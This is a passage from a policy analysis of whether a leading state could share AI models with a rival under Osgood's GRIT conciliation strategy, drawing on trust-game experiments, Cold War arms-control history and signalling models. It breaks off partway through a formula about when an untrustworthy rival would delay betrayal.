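A leading state that opens an API to a rival before the rival has done anything is exposed in a way that players who move simultaneously are not. Lindskold (1979), in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, tested this exposure with 96 subjects. The simulated opponent cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and every time in the last ten. In the middle ten, it either kept cooperating half the time or followed graduated reciprocation (GRIT), announcing and carrying out a conciliatory strategy that included some retaliation. Some subjects chose before the opponent, some at the same time and some afterwards, when they could most easily take advantage of its cooperation. In all three cases, GRIT drew more cooperation than cooperating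 half the time did. The difference lasted through the final ten rounds, although the opponent no longer retaliated.

The wording of an offer may also matter. *Styles of Announcing Conciliation* (Lindskold and Finch, 1981) reports an experiment with 48 subjects that compared two handwritten notes the simulated opponent could send after the tenth round. In one, the opponent in effect offered to cooperate if the subject did, while the other began with a plain promise to cooperate. Osgood's strategy requires the plain promise, because its initiatives must go ahead on schedule whatever the opponent has promised. Most proposals for sharing AI with a rival resemble the conditional note.

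### Whether trust has to come first

The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma cannot show whether trust produces cooperation or cooperation produces trust. A player who would like to cooperate but distrusts the other can only protect themselves by defecting, so the other player sees a defector. *Separating Trust from Cooperation in a Dynamic Relationship* (Yamagishi, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2005) describes a game that separates the two. Each player receives ten coins in every round and decides how many to entrust to the partner. Each then decides whether to return the coins the partner entrusted, which double only if returned.

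Suppose both players entrust five coins. Each ends the round with 15 if both return them and with 10 if both keep them. If only one returns them, that player ends with 5 and the other with 20. Keeping the coins is always more profitable within a single round, as defection is in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, a wary player can limit its losses by entrusting very little, while still showing good faith by returning everything it receives.

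Cooperation was higher when players could choose how much to entrust than when a computer chose for them. It rose from 58% to 90% among American players and from 66% to 76% among Japanese players, though the Japanese difference fell just short of statistical significance. The Japanese players began returning coins about 80% of the time as soon as they had a fixed partner, but entrusted few at first. The 45 players who never defected in the first twelve rounds with their partner went from entrusting about five coins on average to almost all ten, while the other 53 went from about four to about six. Yamagishi and colleagues conclude that cooperation leads to trust, rather than the reverse.

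They also found that the most successful players resembled Osgood's initiator. These players returned the coins whatever the partner had done in the previous round, but varied how many they entrusted according to the partner's behavior. They earned 650.8 yen on average, against 477.0 for players who answered defection by both keeping coins and entrusting fewer. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experimenters had paired players using their earlier cooperation rates, so the highest earners may also have had the most cooperative partners.

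Some other results are less encouraging for hostile states. In an earlier version of the game, pairs of players who thought most people untrustworthy cooperated 49% of the time, no more often than similar pairs in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma (53%). The benefit also depended on keeping the same partner. When Americans played with a random partner in each round, they returned the coins only 53% of the time.

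The size of the steps also mattered. In a version without separate rounds, players could entrust 5 yen, wait for its return and entrust another 5. They entrusted 99% of their money and returned what they received 95% of the time. In a related experiment, a fee for each transaction led players to make fewer, larger transfers, and the share of the money that came back fell from 93% to 87%. Each step in AI sharing would similarly require negotiations, security reviews and political effort. That would encourage the leader to take fewer, larger steps, which give the rival more reason to defect.

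In Yamagishi and colleagues' terms, trust is how much a state exposes itself, and cooperation is how it treats what the other side has exposed. API access tests the leader as well as the rival, because the rival entrusts the leader with its requests and comes to depend on the service. The leader can show good faith by not exploiting those requests and by keeping the service running, without giving the rival a more dangerous model.

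### What the games leave out

A player who loses ten coins in one round of the game gets ten more in the next, so the loss doesn't leave them weaker. But a state that uses an AI model to break into another's networks keeps what it learned, and may be stronger at the next step. Players also see immediately whether the coins were returned, while a leader might not discover misuse for months, or at all.

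The players did not know how many rounds there would be, so they always had reason to protect future cooperation. When sharing moves from API access to hosted deployment to weight transfer, both states know the last stage from the beginning. A rival might behave well until it had the weights and then stop, since the leader could no longer withhold that model.

Governments also answer to people who may lose from a reconciliation. Horowitz pointed to American workers in the arms industry, whose jobs depended on the Cold War. His deeper objection was that friendly gestures could do only so much if the superpowers were enemies because their national interests conflicted, and not only because they feared or misunderstood each other. Similarly, if the leader and its rival both want military superiority through AI, GRIT could remove mistaken suspicions but would not settle who should be ahead.

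### Applying the rules to AI sharing

Many existing proposals fix the terms of exchange in advance, such as Forethought's offer of API access in return for a halt to frontier training. Osgood would have regarded that offer as a demand. Staged sharing is closer to GRIT because the leader makes the first concession. But the leader stops sharing if the rival is hostile and waits if the rival does nothing, whereas under GRIT the leader would respond to inaction with further steps of the same size.

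With API access, the leader can raise its risk gradually by adding users, tasks and computing power a little at a time. It could also keep making modest offers even if the rival did not respond, as GRIT's rule on persistence requires. Weight transfer is harder to divide into small steps, since the rival either has a model's weights or does not. The leader could reduce the jump by choosing an older or narrower model. Even then, a rival that behaved well in the small steps might not do so after the large one. The political scientist Nicholas Wheeler has made this objection to GRIT in general.

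Sharing AI in a fixed sequence breaks Osgood's rule that initiatives should be diverse, because every step is the same kind of concession. Osgood argued that repeated concessions in one area weaken the initiator there and limit how the opponent can respond. Here, that area is the leader's main advantage. A rival with weaker models also cannot offer the leader anything equivalent to a frontier model, so it could not follow the example that Osgood wanted each initiative to set.

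A published sequence also breaks Osgood's 1962 rule that steps be unpredictable. The rival would know what was coming next and could prepare to exploit it, or do just enough to obtain it. This is a lesser fault than the lack of diversity, since Osgood's later list omits the rule. The leader could also easily avoid the fault by announcing the overall policy at the start and each step only shortly before taking it.

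Osgood wanted the initiator to show sincerity through a clear change of policy at the start, without threats that contradicted it. If a leading state offered API access while tightening its export controls on chips, the rival would probably judge its intentions by the controls. Keeping existing controls would do less damage than adding new ones during the process, and it is easier to defend because Osgood allowed the initiator to preserve its security base.

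Osgood's strategy requires the leader to announce each step publicly and deliver it on schedule. Announcing a step and inviting a response would be easy, but delivering it on time might be harder. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models had nothing to do with any particular country's behaviour, and a similar order in the middle of an announced initiative would break the leader's promise even if the rival had done nothing wrong. The ability to withdraw access quickly protects the leader, but it also makes each offer less convincing.

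Osgood wanted early initiatives to be obviously friendly, but API access, the safest stage for the leader, is the least convincing to the rival. It exposes the rival to surveillance and a sudden cutoff, so suspicious officials could reasonably see it as an intelligence operation. The rival can check that the model works, but can't easily check that it is the leader's best. Weight transfer would be a much clearer sign of goodwill, because the rival could examine the model and use it without permission.

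### Retaliation and weight transfer

Read literally, the rule on retaliation concerns nuclear weapons, and sharing an AI model leaves the leader with as many as before. The rule also allows the leader to make concessions it cannot undo, provided that its deterrent survives.

An advanced model might help the rival weaken that deterrent, for instance by helping it find hidden missile submarines or break into the networks through which a government commands its forces. If so, transferring the model's weights would break Osgood's first rule. The leader could use its own copy for defence, but it could not assume that defence would keep pace with attack. Osgood's second rule, on conventional aggression, could also apply to cyberattacks. After the rival had the model, the leader would still need to be able to respond to them in proportion, without having to choose between doing nothing and a much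 more dangerous response.

Weight transfer would also remove the mildest form of retaliation, suspending access. With API access, the leader can cut off the accounts responsible for an attack and leave the others running. This resembles the limited retaliation in Lindskold's experiments, where the conciliatory player answered exploitation without abandoning the strategy. After a transfer, the leader would have to respond outside the sharing programme, for example with sanctions, tighter controls on chips or a cyberattack of its own.

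### A version that would follow the rules

A leader using GRIT would first decide what it must protect. It would keep its nuclear forces secure, strengthen its cyber defences and preserve enough computing power to respond if the process failed. Before each step, its military and intelligence agencies would assess whether the model on offer could threaten any of these.

The leader would then announce a policy of reducing tension over AI, promise not to add restrictions for a set period except in response to a specific attack, and begin with several small initiatives of different kinds. It might give some of the rival's hospitals API access, publish a tool for repairing software flaws, and invite the rival's scientists to observe safety tests of a new model. It could also announce a limit on one military use of AI and let the rival inspect the evidence of compliance. The leader would give a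 date for each initiative and invite a response, perhaps suggesting examples, but would not insist on any particular response.

The rival could respond in any area it chose, for example by opening a laboratory to visitors, sharing reports of AI accidents or restraining a hacking group. If it did, the leader could widen API access to industry or reserve machines for the rival in the provider's cloud. If it did nothing, the leader would carry out the initiatives it had announced and add others of similar size for a period it had fixed privately in advance, perhaps a year. A time limit departs a little from Osgood, who asked only for "a considerable period", but it would limit the number of unanswered concessions. If the rival abused one form of access, the leader would suspend that form, explain why, and continue with the rest.

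Weight transfer could be one initiative among many in this version. The leader might hand over the weights of an older model, or of a narrow one useful mainly for defence, if the rival could keep them permanently without weakening the leader's deterrent. The weights of a frontier model would have to meet the same condition. Otherwise the leader would have to leave them out of GRIT and share them, if at all, under a negotiated agreement.

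## How fast trust grew between Washington and Moscow

A leader that shared AI under Osgood's strategy would need to estimate how long to wait for a response and how long the whole process might take. US-Soviet relations offer the best evidence, because both states made conciliatory moves on known dates. Some moves drew a reply within days, but one went unmatched for almost nineteen months. Binding agreements to give up important weapons took years.

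### The summer of 1963

In October 1962, the Cuban Missile Crisis brought the two states close to nuclear war. On June 10, 1963, President Kennedy gave a speech at American University in Washington that asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union. He also promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech records. The Soviet government switched off its radio jammers so that its citizens could hear the speech, according to Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK’s Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, and printed the full text in *Pravda* and *Izvestia*. More substantial steps followed:

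- On June 15, five days after the speech, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers.
- On June 20, after ten days, the two governments signed an agreement to set up a "hotline" between their capitals for use in emergencies.
- On July 2, after about three weeks, Khrushchev offered a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.
- On July 25, after six and a half weeks, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The three governments signed it on August 5, and it entered into force on October 10, four months after the speech.

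This pace is remarkable for two hostile states, but much of what happened that summer had begun long before the speech. Khrushchev gave up very little by halting bomber production. *Chruschtschows Westpolitik 1955 bis 1964* (Wettig, 2016), a German edition of Soviet records, includes a conversation he had with the British opposition leader Harold Wilson on the day of Kennedy's speech. Khrushchev told Wilson that bombers had lost their importance, since an enemy would destroy them on their bases in the first minutes of a war. He had told a British prime minister in 1956 that building them was a waste of money. Wilson remarked that the Americans had stopped making them too.

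The hotline was also an old idea. Drafts had existed since 1954, according to *treaties 1963*, a summary by PNND, a network of parliamentarians who favour disarmament. *Hotline*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), says negotiators "completed negotiations" on June 20, so the ten days cover only the end of the process.

The 1963 test ban had taken eight years. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) traces it to a Soviet proposal of May 1955. In March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would stop testing if others did, and by that autumn the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped. The pause lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric tests in September 1961. Kennedy and the British prime minister offered a ban on atmospheric tests that month, and Moscow refused. When Kennedy announced in his speech that negotiators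 would visit Moscow, Khrushchev had already agreed to receive them, and they went on to conclude the 1963 treaty.

Neither side gave up much permanently. Kennedy's pledge would lapse if any other country tested, and the treaty let both states keep testing underground, as they did for three more decades. To win his military chiefs' support, Kennedy promised them an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. A government that wanted to share AI with a rival might have to make similar promises to its own armed forces, such as faster development of military AI, and the rival would notice those promises too.

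### Why the thaw slowed

By autumn, the exchange was slowing. The best-known explanation is by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, whose article "The Kennedy Experiment" treated the episode as a real-world trial of unilateral initiatives. Etzioni gives several reasons in passages quoted by the Clinton St. Quarterly. The administration thought Western hopes for further agreements were too high. Allies, above all West Germany, objected more and more bitterly. An election year was approaching, and the administration seemed not to want more accommodations before it.

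Etzioni also points to a danger that Washington apparently had not foreseen. The Soviet Union reciprocated American concessions, rather than exploiting them as critics had warned, and then made offers of its own. In July, for example, Khrushchev proposed a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Soviet bloc, an awkward idea for West Germany, which did not recognise East Germany. Washington would weaken the new mood if it didn't respond to such offers, but "could lose control of the experiment" if it kept responding.

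Etzioni may have exaggerated the stall. In an earlier article for the Belfer Center, Bunn says that Etzioni missed initiatives that continued under President Johnson. Each side announced cuts in its production of nuclear weapons material, its military spending and its front-line troops in Central Europe. They consulted informally beforehand but did not negotiate the details or verify the cuts. Still, the largest remaining item, a ban on all nuclear tests, made little progress. Kimball and Boese think the treaty's success contributed to this, because the public lost interest once the explosions moved underground. Governments did not complete a comprehensive ban until 1996.

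A leading state that shared AI could lose control in the same way. It might plan to offer its rival API access for hospitals, only for the rival to invite foreign inspectors into its own laboratories and ask the leader to do the same. Refusing would make the first offer look insincere. The leader's allies could be as difficult as West Germany was, especially if they had paid for access that the rival was now getting as a reward.

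### Whether the speech or the crisis produced the thaw

Osgood counted 1963 as evidence for his strategy, GRIT, but it is unclear whether GRIT influenced Kennedy. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of it, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. But Bunn says Kennedy knew Osgood's 1962 book. The archival evidence is thin. Bidgood notes that the guide to Kennedy's papers lists the book twice, once as a gift from a man in Ann Arbor, Michigan, which shows that a copy reached the White House but not that Kennedy read it.

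Osgood's strategy could have worked for Kennedy even if he had never read Osgood, so the more important question is whether Kennedy's gesture caused the Soviet response. McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China in the Biden White House, credits the missile crisis instead in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). McGuire argues that nuclear talks between the two states produced nothing of substance until the crisis gave their leaders a visceral sense of responsibility for preventing catastrophe. Nine months later, they had signed the hotline agreement and were finishing the test ban. McGuire adds that Chinese leaders have had no such experience and so have less reason to negotiate in good faith about AI.

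The crisis probably did make both leaders more willing to compromise. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would drop his absolute opposition to inspections. The two sides then argued for months over the number, with Moscow offering two or three a year and Washington wanting more. Khrushchev ended the argument on July 2 by proposing a ban that left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspections to detect. The crisis does not explain why he waited until then, but Kennedy's speech might. Khrushchev told the American negotiator Averell Harriman on July 26 that it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, though this was also a polite thing to say to a guest who had just concluded a treaty.

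Khrushchev had other motives as well. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev opened the July talks by complaining that military spending left less for other purposes. According to *This Day In History*, American officials believed that his quarrel with China made him keener to improve relations with the West. Wettig describes the change in Soviet policy as purely tactical. Khrushchev still wanted to force the Western powers out of Berlin, but he had realised that the balance of power was against him and stopped making every other agreement wait for a settlement there.

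If Wettig is right, the exchanges of 1963 revealed little about Soviet intentions. Khrushchev reciprocated because it suited him, and the treaty worked because neither side had to trust the other to sign it. A rival could likewise reciprocate an offer of API access because it suited them, without giving up any of its long-term aims.

McGuire instead concludes that the United States should widen its lead in AI until China needs an agreement. Wettig's account partly supports this, because Soviet weakness helped make Khrushchev accommodating in 1963. But the same weakness had earlier led him to put missiles in Cuba, because he had too few that could reach the United States from Soviet soil.

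### Gorbachev's moratorium and the INF Treaty

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, made unilateral gestures more persistently than Kennedy had. In April he froze the deployment of intermediate-range missiles in Europe. On August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, he stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, saying that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and could not adequately verify a ban. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times while American tests continued, then resumed Soviet testing on February 26, 1987, after almost nineteen months.

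Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985 and in Reykjavik in October 1986. At Reykjavik they came close to agreeing on deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but the talks failed over Reagan's plan for a space-based missile defence. Reagan offered to share the defence with the Soviet Union once it worked. Gorbachev replied that he could not take this seriously when the United States would not share even milking machines. The offer is one of the closest Cold War precedents for a leader sharing their country's most advanced technology with a rival, and Gorbachev judged it by the export controls already in place.

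Two days after Soviet testing resumed, Gorbachev made a much more useful concession. He had insisted that any missile agreement also restrict the American defence plan, and he now dropped that condition for intermediate-range missiles. On December 8, 1987, he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 28 months after the start of the moratorium and six years after Reagan had first proposed eliminating this class of missile. It entered into force in June 1988. Over the next three years the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each side's inspectors checked the other's work.

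The moratorium may have helped by persuading Western publics that Gorbachev was serious, but his willingness to accept inspections and to give up more than twice as many missiles as the Americans did mattered at least as much to the treaty. All of these concessions came after a change of leader in Moscow, and it would be hard to argue that small American gestures caused that change.

On December 7, 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years, without waiting for negotiations. The plan included withdrawing 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, which would make a surprise attack on Western Europe harder. The new American president, George H. W. Bush, ordered a policy review and did not offer matching reductions until late May 1989, almost six months after the speech. A treaty on conventional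 forces followed in November 1990. By then, communist rule had collapsed across most of Eastern Europe and Germany had reunified.

*Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021) examines nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States and finds that American officials assessed five correctly, including troop cuts in 1960 and 1988. Washington misjudged a troop cut in 1956. Bowen argues that the political risk to the leader explains these results better than what the state gives up, because foreign officials believe a leader who visibly acts against powerful groups at home, such as the military. On this view, Gorbachev's 1988 cut was persuasive partly because his own generals had reason to resent it.

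### The exchange of 1991

In August 1991, hardliners tried and failed to overthrow Gorbachev, and the Soviet Union began to break up. On September 27, Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. Eight days later, on October 5, Gorbachev announced broadly similar measures. In January 1992, Bush announced further cuts, and the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, responded the next day.

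Bunn calls these the fastest nuclear arms reductions ever, and Bidgood treats them as a second use of GRIT. They were certainly faster than reductions negotiated by treaty. The two states had signed the START treaty on long-range weapons that July, after nine years of talks, and it took effect only in December 1994.

Political change probably explains the speed of the 1991 exchange of pledges better than trust built up step by step. The Soviet military alliance had dissolved in July. Many of the American weapons in Germany had such short ranges that they could have hit only Germany or countries that were no longer enemies. Washington also feared that thousands of Soviet warheads could fall into the wrong hands as the Soviet Union broke up, and wanted Moscow to collect them while it still could. The pledges were not legally binding and provided for no inspections, so the United States could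 not confirm how many warheads Russia destroyed.

### The durations compared

The table counts each duration from the first move in the row. The agreement did not always concern the same weapons as that move.

| First move | Reply | Binding agreement | What the states gave up | How they could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's speech and testing pledge, June 1963 | 5 days for bombers, 10 for the hotline | Signed after 8 weeks, in force after 4 months | Nuclear tests anywhere but underground | Resume testing |
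| Gorbachev's testing moratorium, August 1985 | No matching halt in almost 19 months | INF Treaty signed after 28 months, in force after 34 | Soviet tests for a time, then both sides' intermediate-range missiles | Resume testing; build new missiles over several years |
| Gorbachev's troop cut, December 1988 | Almost 6 months | Treaty signed after 23 months | Troops, then tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe | Rebuild and redeploy the forces |
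| Bush's withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons, September 1991 | 8 days | None | Most deployed short-range nuclear weapons | Redeploy stored warheads; replace destroyed ones over years |

Replies came fastest when they required little sacrifice or when the other side already had reasons to make them. Concessions that affected core military capability took years, except in 1991, when they followed the collapse of the Warsaw Pact and the near-collapse of the Soviet government. This is only a rough pattern from a few cases, and those cases may make gestures look more effective than they are, because people remember the ones that worked. In 2022, President Biden pledged that the United States would not conduct anti-satellite missile tests that create debris. Bunn notes that scores of countries had joined the pledge by June 2023, but Russia and China had not.

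States have also reversed some of the slower agreements. In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, Sokov and Potter (2018) described the whole structure of American-Russian reductions as unravelling and thought the INF Treaty increasingly likely to collapse. The United States withdrew from it in 2019, accusing Russia of violations. The treaty had lasted three decades, far longer than the good relations that produced it.

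### What the comparison misses

API access resembles Kennedy's testing pledge in that the leader can offer it in a single announcement and end it almost as quickly. A rival might well respond within days. The leader would then need to find out whether the rival had already decided to take that step anyway, as Moscow had when it halted bomber production. For example, the United States would learn little from a Chinese promise to keep its most capable models closed if Chinese security officials already wanted that.

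Weight transfer has no counterpart in the table. In every case, the states gave up or paused some of their own capabilities, which each could restore without the other's permission. When the Soviet Union broke the testing pause in September 1961, the United States resumed underground tests that same month and atmospheric tests the following April. The United States lost some time, but the Soviet Union had gained no American weapons from the pause. After a weight transfer, though, the rival would keep the model. McGuire points out that the United States and the Soviet Union never assisted each other's nuclear weapons programmes, and argues that the United States and China should not help each other develop advanced AI.

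That history means the pace of Cold War disarmament is probably too optimistic a guide to the later stages of AI sharing, though it does not prove that such sharing must fail, since neither superpower tried it. Even the INF Treaty was easier to abandon partway through than a weight transfer would be. The two sides destroyed their missiles over three years, and either could have stopped if inspectors had found the other cheating. A leading state that hands over a model's weights does so all at once, so it would need from the start the confidence that Washington and Moscow could build while they destroyed their missiles.

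## When a small step reveals a rival's intentions

Under staged sharing, a leader has to get most of the confidence it needs for a weight transfer from the rival's behaviour during the earlier steps. Good behaviour is evidence of good intentions only if a rival with bad intentions would have behaved differently. When Khrushchev halted bomber production in 1963, for example, Washington learned little about his intentions, because he already thought bombers were a waste of money. Game theorists have worked out which steps would reveal more, and their answer is a problem for a plan that begins with the safest step available.

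### Kydd's model of reassurance

The standard model comes from political scientist Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). Its central result is that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A risky concession is then a costly signal of trustworthiness. Kydd applies the model to Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War.

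Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned the model into a laboratory game of two rounds. In each round, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Each knows whether it is trustworthy itself, but not whether the other is. The second round pays as follows:

| What happens | A trustworthy player earns | An untrustworthy player earns |
|---|---|---|
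| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| The player defects and its partner cooperates | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Both defect | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| The player cooperates and its partner defects | $0 | $0 |

A trustworthy player does best when both cooperate, while an untrustworthy player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. If this were the only round, an untrustworthy player would always defect, and a trustworthy player should cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to be trustworthy. Two trustworthy players who each put the chance below 50% will both defect, although both would rather have cooperated.

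The first round has the same payoffs as the second, scaled up or down, and each player sees the other's first move before choosing again. If the stakes in the first round are much lower than in the second, an untrustworthy player may cooperate at first in order to exploit its partner later. If they are too high, even a trustworthy player will not risk cooperating. At stakes between these extremes, trustworthy players cooperate and untrustworthy ones defect, so each player can tell from the first round whether the other is trustworthy.

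These payoffs determine the size of the in-between range. Let *t* be the probability each player assigns to the other being trustworthy, and suppose that *t* is below one half. An untrustworthy player that cooperates in the first round gives up 33 cents multiplied by the first-round stakes, whatever its partner does. In return, it has a chance *t* of exploiting a trustworthy partner in the second round, which pays 67 cents more than mutual defection, multiplied by the second-round stakes. It will therefore pretend to be trustworthy unless the first-round stakes are at least 2*t* times the second-round stakes.

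A trustworthy player can also gain 67 cents in the second round, but it risks less in the first. It loses 33 cents by cooperating with an untrustworthy partner and gains 33 cents by cooperating with a trustworthy one. It will take that risk if the first-round stakes are at most 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) times the second-round stakes.

When *t* is one third, the first-round stakes can be anywhere from two-thirds of the second-round stakes to twice as large. When *t* is one tenth, they have to be between 20% and 25% of the second-round stakes. The range never disappears, so Kydd concludes that trustworthy states can always find a suitable first step, however suspicious they are. But as *t* falls, the range becomes so narrow that governments could easily miss it. A leader would struggle to tell whether API access for the rival's hospitals is worth 20% as much to the rival as a weight transfer, or only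 2%. Offensive realists, who hold that states have to assume the worst about each other, call this the Goldilocks problem and doubt that real states can solve it.

Staged sharing also gives an untrustworthy rival more reason to pretend to be trustworthy than the game does. In the game, when *t* is one tenth, an untrustworthy player that behaves well in the first round will probably have nobody to exploit in the second, because its partner is probably untrustworthy too. A rival that has read the leader's published plan to transfer weights can be much more confident that good behavior will earn it the weights.

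### Watson's models of starting small

Two rounds are too few to represent a process that might have dozens of steps. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, models a long-term partnership in which neither partner knows what kind of partner the other is. They set the stakes together, and each decides separately, over time, whether to cooperate or betray the other. They begin with low stakes. A companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), finds that the stakes then grow and that two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are at first.

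The papers differ on how quickly the partners learn each other's intentions. In the most efficient arrangements, which the 2002 paper studies, good and bad partners reveal themselves quickly. The 1999 paper adds a strong condition about renegotiation, and under that condition they no longer do. Governments sharing AI would probably be closer to the 1999 case, because either could try to renegotiate the schedule after an election or a crisis.

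In both models, the partners also choose the stakes. In AI sharing, they would only partly control them, because access to the leader's best model becomes more valuable to the rival whenever the leader's developers improve it.

### What players did in the laboratory

To test Kydd's model, Yoder and Haynes recruited 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, for 18 sessions at Purdue University and collected 8,046 observations. Software paired the players at random, gave each a type, and told them whether the chance that their partner was trustworthy was one third, one half or two thirds. The first-round stakes ranged from one fifth to twice the second-round stakes. Between rounds, players guessed their partner's type, earning 50 cents if they were right, and stated how confident they were.

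The players' behaviour changed with the stakes much as Kydd's model predicts. Untrustworthy players often cooperated when the first-round stakes were lowest, and trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves. Trustworthy players made nearly 85% of them when the stakes were highest. Players recognised this, and their trust rose more after a partner cooperated at high stakes. But trustworthy players were also less willing to cooperate at high stakes, so pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

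However, players cooperated much less than the model predicts. Yoder and Haynes tested 18 combinations of stakes and initial trust, and in 14 of them the model predicts that two trustworthy players will always cooperate in the second round. Averaged over the levels of trust, the cooperation rate peaked at just over 40%, when the first-round stakes were 0.6 times the second-round stakes. Even with a two-thirds chance that the partner was trustworthy, it peaked at 54%. With a one-third chance, between 60% and 80% of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. These results cast doubt on Kydd's claim that trustworthy states can overcome any amount of initial distrust.

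Excessive pessimism seems to explain part of the shortfall. When the other players' actual behavior made cooperating in the first round the better choice, trustworthy players still defected 43.4% of the time. In one condition with high trust, cooperating in the first round had an expected payoff of 91 cents, compared with 65 cents for defecting. The players who defected in such situations also learned less from what they saw. Their trust rose by 19 percentage points after a partner cooperated, compared with 25 for players who had cooperated. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators. Practice did not meaningfully change how people played.

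Yoder and Haynes accept that officials might be more rational than students and so fit Kydd's predictions better. But the students had an easier task because they knew the exact odds that their partner was trustworthy. A government would have to estimate those odds, often with hostile factions arguing over the evidence.

Political psychologists also have reasons to expect officials to discount a rival's good behaviour. *Roundtable XI-4* (Jervis, Stein and colleagues, 2019) discusses *Trusting Enemies*, Nicholas Wheeler's book about how leaders of hostile states come to trust each other. Stein explains that people who have settled on an image of an enemy tend to explain away information that contradicts it. Wheeler adds that how much a gesture seems to risk or sacrifice depends on the receiver's perception. In 1977, the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat flew to Jerusalem and recognised Israel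 before its parliament, which was about as politically risky a gesture as an Arab leader could make. According to Wheeler, the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, still did not take it as proof of peaceful intent. Stein disagrees about the gesture's overall effect, arguing that most of Israel's senior leaders read Sadat correctly and began to consider giving up the Sinai, though even in Stein's account two years of hard bargaining followed.

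Sadat's visit was also a much larger gesture than a small first step in sharing AI. If it left Begin doubtful, a leader might learn almost nothing from hearing that a rival's hospitals had obeyed an API contract.

### How many tests the leader would need

Suppose that the leading state gains *G* by transferring weights to a trustworthy rival and loses *L* by transferring them to an untrustworthy one. If *p* is the probability that the rival is trustworthy, the transfer is worthwhile when *pG* is at least (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that *p* must be at least *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss is nine times the gain, the leading state should transfer the weights only when *p* is at least 0.9.

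Suppose the leader starts with *p* at 0.3 and treats each step as a test, which the rival passes by behaving well. A trustworthy rival passes with probability only 0.9 because the leader can be wrong about what it did. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) distinguishes mistrust, which is uncertainty about what kind of opponent one faces, from misperception, which is uncertainty about what the opponent has done. For instance, if criminals in the rival's territory attacked the leader's banks, the leader might blame the rival's government even though it had nothing to do with the attack.

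The calculation is easiest with odds, the chance that the rival is trustworthy divided by the chance that it is not. The leader starts at odds of 3 to 7 and needs odds of 9 to 1, which are 21 times as high. Each passed test multiplies the odds by the probability that a trustworthy rival would pass, divided by the probability that an untrustworthy one would.

With API access, the leader could use a test that is easy to pass, such as whether the rival keeps to the terms of use. An untrustworthy rival might pass this with probability 0.8, because it gives up little by behaving well. The leader could instead use a test that requires the rival to give up more, which an untrustworthy rival passes with probability only 0.45.

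| | Cheap API-level test | Costlier test |
|---|---|---|
| A pass multiplies the odds by | 1.125 | 2 |
| Passes needed if there are no failures | 26 | 5 |
| Chance that a trustworthy rival passes all of them | 6% | 59% |
| A failure multiplies the odds by | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Average number of tests for a trustworthy rival, if the leader continues after failures | About 85 | 7 or 8 |

The process would take far more than 26 small tests. A trustworthy rival would almost certainly fail at least one of the 26 by bad luck, and would need about six more passes to make up for each failure. If the leader ended the process at the first failure, it would reject 94% of trustworthy rivals.

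The leader learns the least about a rival's intentions from the safest steps. API access for a few hospitals is safe because it gives the rival little to exploit, but that also means an untrustworthy rival gives up little by behaving well.

The laboratory results suggest that even small steps might be more informative than the hypothetical low-stakes test. If about half of Yoder and Haynes' players were trustworthy, a cooperative move multiplied the odds that a player was trustworthy by almost 1.5 at the lowest stakes and by more than 5 at the highest. The leader would need about eight passes on a test as informative as those low-stakes moves, or two on a test as informative as the high-stakes moves. But each game lasted only two rounds, so players had no chance to build up a good record over many small steps.

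The example also assumes that the tests are independent, so that an untrustworthy rival is as likely to fail the tenth as the first. That would be reasonable if failures came from careless officials or sudden temptation, but much less so if the government is deliberately behaving well until it has the weights.

### Wheeler's objection

Wheeler's core objection to GRIT, in a passage Bidgood quotes from *Trusting Enemies*, is that the temptation to take advantage grows with each round of concessions and nothing in GRIT ensures that a partner will resist it. Good behaviour in one round is therefore only limited evidence of how the partner will behave in the next.

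A simplified formula shows when an untrustworthy rival would wait. Suppose that it could betray the leader now for a gain of *S*, or behave well for one more step and then betray the leader for a gain of *gS*, where *g* is the growth in stakes. Let *d* be its discount factor, the value today of a gain of 1 at the next step. Waiting is better when

*d* × *g* > 1

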